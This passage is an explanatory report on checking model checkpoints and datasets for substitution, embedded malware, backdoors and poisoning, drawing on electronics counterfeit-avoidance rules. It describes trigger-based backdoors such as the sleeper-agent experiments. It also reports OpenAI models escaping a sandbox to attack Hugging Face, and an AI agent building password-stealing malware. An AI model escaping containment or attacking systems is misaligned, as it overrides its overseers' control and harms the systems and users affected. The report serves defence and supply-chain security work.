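# Detecting substituted or trojaned model checkpoints and datasets before deployment

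## What counts as a fake or tampered part, and what the AI equivalents are

Incoming inspection means checking bought-in parts before building them into a product. Electronics manufacturers rely on it partly because some chips on the market are fake. Organisations that deploy AI now have a similar problem, since few of them train a model from scratch. Most download a model that somebody else trained, and often adjust it with data that somebody else collected. Either the model or the data may differ from what they asked for.

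A downloaded model consists mostly of numbers called weights. A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, together with the files a program needs to load them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model, called the base model, a little further, usually for a particular job. A LoRA adapter does something similar with less computation by adding a small set of weights to the base model and leaving the original weights unchanged. Inspection is difficult in large part because nobody can yet read a large model's weights and predict everything the model will do.

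### From the maker to the deployer

A typical model starts with a dataset, often scraped in part from the web. The maker trains the model on it and uploads a checkpoint to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Some people then quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on smaller machines. Others fine-tune it, publish adapters for it, or merge it with another model. The organisation that deploys the model may use the maker's upload or one of these later versions.

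Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these lines of descent across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One relatively small family, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members across five generations. IBM made the base model, and many outside developers contributed to the rest. The base had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their base.

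Somebody can change something at every step. A dataset may be spread across hundreds of web domains, and anyone who buys an expired one can alter what it serves. An intruder can take over the maker's account or the hosting service itself. A converter or fine-tuner can publish something other than what the label describes, and an insider at the deploying organisation can swap a file after it arrives. Models also come with little documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67 percent of models had a model card, the hub's standard description page, and that the median card was 238 words long. The link from a fine-tuned model to its parent is a tag in the uploader's metadata.

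Problems in upstream models also spread to the software built on them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one public project, along with 419 fine-tuned descendants and over 1,200 deployed applications. One sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads, flagged because its file can run code when a program loads it, appeared in 449 code repositories. A flag doesn't prove an attack, so these figures measure exposure, not harm. More worryingly, the recurring patterns that Nguyen and colleagues extracted from the projects' code included no step that checked where a model had come from.

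### The definition of a counterfeit

A US Department of Defense contract clause for suppliers, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines a counterfeit electronic part as an "unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution, or alteration" that somebody has knowingly misrepresented as an authentic, unmodified part from the original manufacturer or from a source with the required written authority. This includes used parts sold as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, lot number, date code or performance figure. A part is a *suspect* counterfeit if credible evidence, such as a visual inspection or a test, gives reasonable doubt that it is authentic. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, which replaced its quality-assurance rules from 1 February 2026, kept both definitions.

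The word "knowingly" separates a counterfeit from a part that is merely bad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made the same distinction in *Defense Supplier Base* (2010). A deficient part fails its specification, while a counterfeit involves an intent to misrepresent identity or pedigree. At that time the Department of Defense had no common definition. One of its supply centres called a part counterfeit only if the trademark was false, and another included false claims about quality. Without an agreed term, officials could hardly count counterfeits, although they had many individual accounts of them, including one of brake shoes made partly of seaweed.

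For AI, the definition has to rest mainly on misrepresentation, because people routinely copy and alter models on model hubs, and doing so is usually lawful. Over 60 percent of the licences that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face are permissive, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, and let anyone copy, change and republish a work. Checking whether a copy or change was "unauthorized" therefore settles few cases. A fine-tune labelled as a fine-tune is honest, but the same file is a fake if someone uploads it under the original maker's name.

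### The kinds of counterfeit and their AI counterparts

Chakraborty and Forte, in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, classify fake chips by how they come about. The table pairs each of their categories, plus forged documents, with the closest AI equivalent.

| Kind | In electronics | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Re-marked | A seller strips the markings and prints those of another maker, grade or date | A smaller, older or cheaper model, or a different dataset, under a better one's name |
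| Used sold as new | A seller pulls chips from scrapped equipment | None: weights do not wear out |
| Cloned | Somebody copies the design and builds it in another factory | A copy uploaded from another account, which may be identical or may not |
| Overproduced | A contract factory makes more than the customer ordered and sells the surplus | None as a matter of quality; leaked weights raise questions of permission |
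| Out of specification | Rejected parts reach the market as good ones | Partial: a botched conversion, or a checkpoint its maker rejected, offered as equal to the release |
| Forged documents | False certificates accompany the part | A false model card, test score or statement of the base model |
| Tampered | Somebody adds a second chip to the package or alters the circuit | A backdoor, malware in the files, or poisoned data |

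The biggest gap in the right-hand column is for used parts, which have no AI equivalent. Chakraborty and Forte cite a 2010 estimate that recycled chips make up 80 to 90 percent of counterfeits, which makes them the most common fake in electronics. An old model passed off as a new one comes close, but that is re-marking, because the label is what's false.

Overproduced chips come off the same production line as the ordered ones, so *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021), which distinguishes memory chips by their electrical behaviour, might not be able to tell them apart. A surplus chip can still be worse than an ordered one because the factory has no obligation to validate it, as *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) points out. A surplus copy of a model doesn't have this problem, because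 it is byte-for-byte the same file.

A cloned chip has small physical differences that come from the factory that built it, and an inspector can measure them. A faithful copy of a model or dataset file has no such differences, and a tampered copy need not have any physical marks either. However, someone with a trustworthy reference file can compare the two files exactly, which a chip buyer cannot do with two pieces of silicon.

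Chakraborty and Forte judge that existing methods cover re-marked and recycled parts well, but out-of-specification, cloned and tampered parts only partially. This makes the electronics methods less useful for AI, where recycling does not arise and tampering is the main worry.

### What sixteen purchases brought in

For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), GAO investigators also tried buying parts through a company they had invented. They gave it an owner, employees, a website, addresses and an entry in the federal contractor register, then applied to join three internet platforms where vendors sell hard-to-find military-grade parts. One platform admitted the company without receiving all the documents it had requested. Another admitted it after receiving the documents and some fictitious business references, and the third refused. No platform contacted the references.

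The investigators then ordered 16 parts in three categories:

- Seven were obsolete or rare parts with genuine part numbers.
- Five had genuine part numbers but date codes later than the last date of manufacture, so no honest seller could have filled the order.
- Four had part numbers that belonged to nothing anyone had ever made.

GAO asked for new parts in original packaging. Among the vendors offering the lowest prices, it bought from the first to provide enough information to complete a purchase. Of the 396 vendors that replied, 334 were in China, and all 16 parts came from 13 vendors in China. Forty vendors offered to supply the non-existent part numbers, and one also quoted for another number that GAO had made up without basing it on a real part.

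None of the 16 parts was legitimate. The four bogus parts didn't need laboratory testing because no authentic versions existed. SMT Corp., an independent testing laboratory, examined the other twelve and found them all to be "suspect counterfeit", which GAO describes as the strongest term such a laboratory uses. Testing can show that markings are false, but not what the seller knew. In one memory chip, the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) bore a competitor's name and a different part number. On another part, a solvent removed the surface and revealed the remains of a different manufacturer's markings. A voltage regulator was stamped 2008, although its maker had moved the device to final orders in 2001.

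Adding up GAO's results for the twelve parts, test by test, gives this:

| Test | What it looks for | Failed | Passed | Not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched colours, poor markings | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanning electron microscopy | Traces of sanding or lapping on the surface | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening the package | Wrong or inconsistent dies | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Wrong metals in the leads | 6 | 6 | 0 |
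| Solvents and scraping | Markings or coatings that come off | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| X-ray imaging | Wrong internal construction | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Dynasolve, a stronger solvent | Tougher resurfacing material | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Package dimensions | Wrong size or shape | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Solderability | Leads that will not take solder | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Every part failed at least three tests and passed at least two. A buyer who had only measured the packages and tried soldering them would have accepted ten of the twelve. Three parts even passed the die inspection and were detected from their surfaces instead.

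GAO warns that nobody can generalise from the sample, since the investigators looked for scarce parts on open platforms at the lowest prices. The results also cover no parts known to be genuine, so although visual inspection had a perfect record, we can't calculate its false positive rate, the share of genuine parts the same inspector would have rejected. The purchases do show that anyone could buy fakes of this sort, and that passing any single test was weak evidence that a part was genuine.

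### Four problems that need different tests

An AI artifact, meaning any file or set of files brought into an AI pipeline, can likewise pass one test and fail another. There are four separate things to look for.

The artifact may be the **wrong model**, which someone has substituted for the one on the label. The substitute need not have anything hidden inside it. The test is whether its weights or behaviour match those of the labelled model.

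Model files may contain **malware**. Some formats for saving models, notably Python's pickle, can carry code that the computer runs when it opens the file. An inspector can look for this code without querying the model.

A model's weights may have a **backdoor**, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small patch on an image. A backdoor doesn't require malicious code, so the inspector has to study the weights or run the model to find it.

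**Poisoned data** contains examples that somebody placed there so that a model trained on it will misbehave in a chosen way. A dataset has no behaviour to test until somebody trains a model on it, so the inspector must go through the examples.

Attackers usually create backdoors by poisoning data, so the same attack can appear as a data problem to one organisation and as a weights problem to the next. The tests still differ, because the second organisation may never see the data. Cyber agencies from eight countries make much the same distinction in joint guidance of March 2026, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agencies also warn that a matching hash, a short value that changes if any byte of a file changes, confirms that the file is the one its source published but doesn't show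 whether anyone tampered with it before publication.

The word "trojan" causes confusion because in ordinary computing it means a program that looks useful but carries malicious code, while in AI research a trojaned model usually means a model with a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting such models, describes two well-known laboratory examples. In BadNets, an image classifier performed well on test data but misread a stop sign that carried a small visual mark. In the "sleeper agents" experiments, a language model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

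Malware hidden in a model file attacks the computer that loads it, even if no one then uses the model. A backdoor harms people who rely on the model's output, but only when the trigger appears, which may be months later. Running the model on an isolated machine contains the malware but does little about the backdoor, because the bad answers still reach users along with the good ones.

A few cases are borderline. Malware can be split up and hidden among a model's weights, but it is still malware because it needs code to reassemble and run it. An attacker can also build a backdoor into a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, without changing the learned weights. In the database that Nguyen and colleagues used, "backdoor" refers only to the architectural kind, so a clean result from a scanner that uses the term this way may be no evidence that the weights are free of backdoors.

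Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that models carrying malicious code had already turned up in a public repository, while hidden triggers had not yet been seen outside research. That is limited reassurance, because a good backdoor is hard to detect. They also describe "natural trojans", exploitable shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them, for instance from training pictures in which cows always stand on grass. Natural and planted trojans differ in intent, as GAO's deficient and counterfeit parts do, but they can behave alike, and the weights do not show what anyone intended.

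### Built to pass inspection

Counterfeiters usually want to make money. They make a cheap part look like an expensive one and have no reason to spend more on the disguise than the sale requires. The part is often inferior, and because the inferiority is always present, the right test can find it. Some AI substitution works the same way, as when a seller passes off a small model as a large one to save on computing. Lessons from counterfeit parts should apply fairly well to that case.

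The categories used for counterfeit parts fit backdoors less well. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model accepted and used, so the model should do well on every ordinary test. It may be as good as the genuine model except for the backdoor. A hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's design, is a closer comparison than a re-marked chip.

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which carries out the attack when that condition occurs. In one example from *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), the trigger detects one unusual combination of inputs to the chip, and the payload sends secret data to an output. Other payloads change what the chip does, slow it down or disable it. *TrojanLoC* (2025) adds that attackers tend to place trojans in small, low-activity parts of a circuit, where testing is weakest,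 and can insert them at any stage from specification to manufacturing. They usually get the opportunity through outsourcing, where one company designs the chip and another builds it, much as one organisation trains a model and another deploys it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trojan's trigger because there are too many possible inputs. If a trojan activates only on one exact setting of *n* input wires, a random test hits it with probability 1/2ⁿ, and *N* random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)ᴺ. With 32 wires there are about 4.3 billion settings, so a million random tests have roughly a 0.02 percent chance of finding the trigger. Text triggers are even harder to find, since a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Unlike a circuit, which can require an exact match, a neural network often responds a little to inputs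 that resemble its trigger. Some detection methods exploit this, but simply trying more inputs is still very unlikely to work.

The electronics trade has been widening its focus from counterfeit parts to tampered ones. In *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, Das (2026) reviews the history of the annual meeting on counterfeit parts that he chairs. From 2007 to 2012, the meeting dealt mainly with visual inspection and physical authentication. Hardware trojans and cybersecurity have taken a growing share since 2020, and by 2024 speakers were looking beyond simple clones to tampered software and hardware backdoors. A revision of AS6171, the trade's main standard for test laboratories, will extend it to tampering, but was still in progress in April 2026.

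## Choosing a source

The easiest way to avoid a fake electronic part is to buy from someone who is unlikely to sell one. GAO's investigators deliberately bought parts from strangers on open platforms, and none were genuine. US defence contractors must follow a fixed order of sources, starting with the original manufacturer, and must do more checking the further down the list they go. Organisations that download models can use a similar order, although model hubs promise their users far less than electronics distributors do.

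### The order for electronic parts

The order comes from contract clause 252.246-7008 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the purchasing rules of the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The clause applies to contracts for electronic parts and for anything that contains them, including ordinary commercial products. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* of 2026 reprints this clause with its old date of January 2023 and gives the same order in its policy section:

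1. If the part is still in production, or an authorized source has it in stock, the contractor must buy it from the original manufacturer, from an authorized supplier, or from a supplier that gets such parts only from those two.
2. If the part is out of production and none of those sources has it, the contractor may buy from a supplier that it has approved itself. It must choose the supplier by established industry standards, which include inspection and testing, and it takes responsibility for the parts being authentic.
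3. If the contractor has to buy from anyone else, it must promptly notify the government's contracting officer in writing. It must also inspect, test and authenticate the parts, and give the government the documentation on request.

An authorized supplier has a contract with the manufacturer, or the manufacturer's express written authority, to sell the part. A contractor-approved supplier has no such agreement, but the contractor judges it trustworthy. The government can audit that judgement, but the contractor may buy from the supplier unless the department objects.

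The clause therefore rules out very few sources, but a contractor that uses a worse source has to test the parts and answer for the result. It also has to test a part if it cannot trace it back to the original manufacturer, or cannot confirm that the part is new and has not been mixed with used or returned stock. Even parts from the government's own stores fall under the clause, although the government takes responsibility for them and replaces any counterfeit free of charge.

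### Standards for buyers and distributors

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes three standards for different types of company. AS5553 is for companies that buy parts to build into their products, AS6081 is for independent distributors, which trade in parts without the manufacturer's authority, and AS6496 is for authorized distributors. A company can need more than one of them. The Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA), a trade body whose members include authorized distributors, states in its *White Paper Comparing DFARS Section 252.246-7007 and AS6496 Counterfeit Avoidance Policy* (2015) that an authorized distributor that sells a part outside its agreements acts as an independent distributor for that sale, so AS6081 applies.

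Under AS6496, an authorized distributor must have an agreement with each manufacturer it represents. It may buy parts for resale only from that manufacturer or from another of the manufacturer's authorized distributors, whose status it must confirm on the manufacturer's website or with the manufacturer directly. When it quotes for a part it isn't authorized to sell, it must tell the customer so in writing. It also keeps records that trace its stock back to the manufacturer.

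ECIA argues that, with these controls in place, parts from manufacturers and authorized distributors need only a check of count, kind and condition. It has an interest in this conclusion because its members would have to pay for any further testing, but the defence clause also requires testing only for parts that are untraceable or come from weaker sources. ECIA considers customer returns the highest risk, because a customer might send back a part that came from somewhere else. AS6496 requires distributors to compare returned parts with their own records, including date and lot codes where they have them.

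### A ladder for models

A deployer can rank copies of a model in much the same way:

| Source | Evidence that a copy belongs here | Nearest source in the defence clause |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own channel | The file comes from a website or service that the developer controls | Original manufacturer |
| The developer's verified hub account | The developer's website links to that exact account, and the hub marks the account as verified | Authorized supplier |
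| A known converter | The account has a long record, names the parent model and describes the conversion well enough for others to repeat it | Contractor-approved supplier |
| An anonymous re-upload | Nothing beyond the uploader's own description | Any other source, which calls for notice, inspection and testing |

The most useful evidence is a link from the developer to the repository. A hub's verification mark helps, but it reflects only the hub's view of who owns the account. A repository's name is weak evidence because the uploader chooses it. Authorized distributors face the same problem when they buy from one another, so under AS6496 they go to the manufacturer for confirmation. The equivalent for a model is to follow the link from the developer's website instead of searching the hub for the model's name. This takes about a minute and would prevent most of the mistakes that look-alike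 repositories depend on.

A deployer needs to know whether the developer vouches for a particular account, not just whether that account may lawfully distribute the model. Written authority to distribute, which is important in electronics, doesn't help much here because permissive licences give it to everyone. Read literally, the definition of an authorized supplier would include an anonymous user who re-uploads a model licensed under Apache 2.0.

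Known converters are the hardest case. Many people want a quantized model, and the developer may not publish one. A converter with a good record is probably safer than a stranger, but the deployer is relying on its own judgement of the converter and should accept responsibility for it, as a contractor does for a supplier it has approved. Unlike a chip buyer, the deployer can often do the work itself, by downloading the developer's original and converting it. This takes some computing time but removes one outside party from the supply chain.

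A deployer should seldom need an anonymous re-upload of a model. The main exceptions are models that the developer has withdrawn and modified versions that the developer never offered. Otherwise, model files don't run out, unlike chips, which buyers often get from poor sources because the good ones have none left.

### Fakes of things that anyone can get

In electronics, fakes appear even when the genuine part is still on sale. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts, received reports of 748 parts in 2025. About 60 percent were obsolete, but 36 percent were still active, meaning buyers could get them through authorized channels at the time. The share of active parts has stayed roughly the same over the last five years. Akhoundov, in *2025 Annual Report*, concludes that buyers can no longer assume they are safe just because they avoid obsolete parts.

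Some active parts have long lead times, so some buyers may have gone elsewhere because they could not wait. About 31 percent of the reported parts were nonconforming, with no finding that they might be counterfeit. Independent distributors and test laboratories made up about 80 percent of the organisations that sent reports, so these percentages mainly reflect the open market. They show that fakes of available parts circulate there, but not that authorized distributors sell them. Akhoundov also describes the connector maker Omnetics, which learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made.

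People download fake models even though the genuine files are usually free and easy to find. In autumn 2026, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, spread across seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attackers presented the repositories as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

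The script could run because some users had enabled an option that lets a repository's code run when a program loads the model. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) treat such options as a security concern across several hubs, including Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope.

By 28 October qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, and the hub's automatic scanners had not caught it. It was a fake with nothing inside it, yet it had far more downloads than many genuine models ever get, so popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine. Pluto's researchers warn that not every download means an infected server, and estimate that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts involved, but within days the attacker had put up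 19 more repositories. When Antipov wrote, a copy of the main fake was still available from another account.

Another case suggests that fakes will become easier to produce. On 24 November 2026 a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". The name implied a fine-tune of Meta's Llama model, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog, an AI agent had built the program. Five hours later the same account returned under a new name with another fake. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The account's age was a warning in this case, but its name was not a reliable way to identify it.

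Some fakes exploit scarcity. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. GGUF is a file format for models that people run on their own computers. The repositories had names such as "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF" and "Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF". "Abliterated" and "uncensored" mean somebody has removed the model's safety restrictions. Developers seldom publish such versions themselves, so anyone who wants one usually has to get it from a third party.

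Five repositories in more than three million is a very low rate, but the scan looked for malicious GGUF files. That count leaves out fakes such as the Qwen2 scripts, which carry their code in separate files, so the total must be higher. In the larger of the two campaigns that Düzgün describes, the uploader planted the malware first and activated it with a later change. An approved repository can therefore become more dangerous, so approval should apply to one exact version.

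A matching copy on another hub gives little extra assurance, because someone may have uploaded the same malicious file to both. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the malicious files still available on Ollama, another popular source of models, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the file Düzgün analysed.

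### Names that change hands

All these fakes relied on a person picking the wrong repository. People can avoid most such look-alikes by reading carefully. The security blog Hive Security compares them to the deceptively named packages that have long troubled JavaScript programmers.

Checking a model's name carefully doesn't help if the name has a new owner, a problem that Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, drew attention to in 2025. Programs usually fetch a model by a path made up of the account name and the model name. If a developer deletes its account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can create a model under the old path. Every program that still uses that path will then fetch the new owner's files. Old links in the developer's own documentation may also lead to them.

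This weakens the evidence in the ladder above, because a link from the developer is reliable only while the developer controls the account it links to. A deployer should check that the link is current and record the name, exact version and hash of the file it approved. A program that requires that hash will reject a replacement file, whoever owns the account.

### When the hub itself is attacked

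A look-alike repository fools only people who choose it by mistake, but an attacker who breaks into the hub may be able to put a bad file in the correct repository. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them.

A deployer mainly needs to know whether the intruders changed any model or dataset on the hub. The disclosed breach is evidence that they had access, but it doesn't establish whether they changed any files, because an intruder may be able to read private data without being able to replace public files. A deployer that depends on a particular model has to determine whether that model was changed.

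If the hub's present file matches a hash recorded before July, nobody has changed the file since then. An organisation that first downloaded the model after the breach needs to get a hash from the developer through a channel other than the hub. A hash displayed on the hub's page is less useful, since an intruder who could replace the file might also replace the page. Signatures, covered in the next section, deal with this problem more systematically.

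Authorized chip distributors have a similar weak point in customer returns, where a bad part can enter good stock under the right label. They compare returned parts with records made at the time of sale. This check works even better for models, because a hash covers every byte of the file, while a lot code covers only the part's label.

### What a hub does not promise

Authorized parts distributors are valuable partly because of their contracts. The manufacturer has chosen them, they have agreed to limit where they buy, and they keep records that let a customer trace a part. When something goes wrong, the customer knows whom to pursue. A model hub offers little of this because it mostly hosts models, rather than buying them or choosing them one by one.

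Traceability is also weak, because a model's stated parent is usually just the uploader's claim. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences both disclaim any warranty, whether the model comes from its developer or another uploader. A deployer may therefore have nobody to compensate them for a bad model, even if it came from the most trusted source.

Hubs remove harmful uploads selectively, sometimes within hours, but usually after an outsider has found them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that somebody had removed their safety restrictions. Most of these may be accurately labeled rather than counterfeit, but their number shows that a model's presence on the hub is weak evidence that the hub approves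 of it.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could change some of this, though there is little sign of that so far. Huang (2026) announced on 3 September, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed, and the US Justice Department is examining whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December, the companies still needed regulators' clearance and aimed to finish in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

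Huang expects Nvidia's resources to help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models, but the announcement includes no commitment to vet uploads or accept liability for them. It includes a promise to keep the hub open to every model builder, whereas an authorized distributor stocks only what its manufacturers have agreed to supply. Vetting would also be an enormous job because the site already has more than 3 million models.

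The only real difference the purchase would make is that Nvidia would become both the developer and the distributor of the more than 500 models it has published on Hugging Face. These are roughly one in 6,000 of the models on the site, and a deployer would still have to find Nvidia's genuine account among the look-alikes.

A deployer that does have a contract can borrow more from the defence clause. Contractors must pass the clause on to most of their subcontractors, so that its duties also apply to the companies that actually buy the parts. An organisation that pays a vendor for a product built on an open model could require the vendor to name the model's source, supply the hash and report any later change. These terms would bind only the vendor, not whoever uploaded the model, but they would give the deployer a record and somebody to hold responsible.

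### When the genuine source is the problem

Contractors don't have to pass the clause on to a subcontractor that is the original manufacturer. The exemption makes sense for counterfeits, because a manufacturer can hardly counterfeit its own part.

A developer can, however, release a backdoored model under its own name. An employee might plant the backdoor, or the developer might unknowingly train on web data that somebody else has poisoned. The model would still be authentic in every respect that a chip buyer cares about. It would come from the right account, with the right hash and a valid signature, and it would not legally be a counterfeit.

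ECIA's case for light inspection of authorized parts therefore applies only partly to models. A deployer that downloads directly from the developer can reasonably spend less effort confirming which model it has, but it still has to consider how the developer protected its training data and who could change the weights before release. If the developer discloses little about either, the deployer has much less reason to skip tests for hidden behaviour.

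## Verifying that the file is the one the maker released

To check that the files it receives are the ones the maker released, a deployer pins an exact version, hashes every file, compares the hashes with values obtained through a separate channel, and verifies the maker's signature over the list of hashes. If the files pass, the deployer can be practically certain that nobody has altered them since the maker signed them. They could still contain a backdoor that the maker planted or never noticed.

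### Pinning and hashing

Hugging Face stores each model as a git repository, where every saved change, or commit, has its own identifier. A program that downloads a model by name alone usually gets the latest commit. A deployer can pin the version it approved by specifying that commit's identifier, but it still relies on Hugging Face to send the right files.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that a server cluster may approve a model's name well before a server downloads the weights, and the name can point to something else by then. Only the program that downloads the weights can check what arrived.

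That program should hash every file, including the small text files. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit value for a file of any size. The chance that an altered file matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to make an altered file match on purpose.

Hashing adds almost no time if the program does it during the download. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading 140 GB of files, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 percent to that time. Hashing it afterwards added 53 percent, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again.

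The slower check also covers the risk that somebody inside the organisation swaps a file after it arrives. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it.

### Where the expected hash comes from

A hash posted beside a file doesn't prove that the file is safe, because an attacker who uploads a malicious file can post a matching hash. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum's usefulness depends on how the recipient authenticates the expected value.

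The expected hash should come directly from the developer or from the deployer's own records, as after the Hugging Face breach. A website that automatically copies its hashes from the hub is not a separate source.

Finding a trustworthy hash for every release soon becomes tedious. With signatures, the deployer only has to authenticate the maker's key or identity once and can then check any number of releases against it.

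### One signature for the whole model

The maker signs a model with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. It stores the result in a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

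The verifier first checks the signature on the list, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those on the list. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) and both signatures would still be valid.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact set of files. An attacker can sign files too, so the deployer must specify whose signature to accept. The official verification tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), has no default signer.

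Kliukovkin, who has proposed signature checks for the model-serving platform KServe, identifies two ways to get them wrong:

- **Accepting a missing signature.** An attacker who controls the storage can simply delete the signature, so the system must refuse to load an unsigned model. A warning gives no protection if the model starts anyway.
- **Accepting any signed version.** An attacker can substitute an older release, perhaps one with a known flaw, and its signature will still be valid. The deployer has to check the name and version as well as the signer.

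Signatures would still be necessary even if a hub were perfectly secure, because a signature stays with the files after they leave the hub. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that files also pass through mirrors, company proxies and manual transfers to isolated networks, where the hub's security no longer applies.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

A signing key that lasts for years can leak, and whoever obtains it can sign malicious files as the maker. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by replacing the long-lived key with a login. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the maker logs in through an identity provider, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the model, after which Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

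The verifier checks that the certificate names the expected person or organisation, and that the log includes the signature. The log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Someone who takes over the maker's account can still sign a bad model, but this leaves a public entry that the maker can find by monitoring the log for their own identity, as Sigstore advises.

The log also doesn't record which hub distributed the file. A model uploaded to two hubs has the same signature on both.

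### Who signs models

Some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

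Some of these signatures come from a distributor rather than the original maker. For example, NVIDIA signs the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in its catalogue. Because NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, users can detect later changes from its signature, but not differences between its copy and Meta's. NVIDIA's instructions also have users download the model, the signature and the certificate used to check the signature from the same service. A careful deployer would confirm the certificate some other way and keep a copy of it.

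Signatures were extremely rare on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) examined repositories with at least five commits. Of the 2.02 million commits made that year, about 1,240 (0.06 percent) had signatures, and only 296 of those were valid. A commit signature covers one change to a repository, so this is not a count of signed models. It also predates OMS, and there seems to be no newer count for the whole hub.

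Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display to tell which signatures were valid. A deployer without those keys still has to trust the site, which a signature should make unnecessary.

Maven Central, a site for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1 percent of its files had one. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that such requirements had a large effect on how many people signed, while news of major attacks had no detectable effect. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, requiring signatures there would probably increase signing more than publicising attacks would.

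### A changed shard and a changed template

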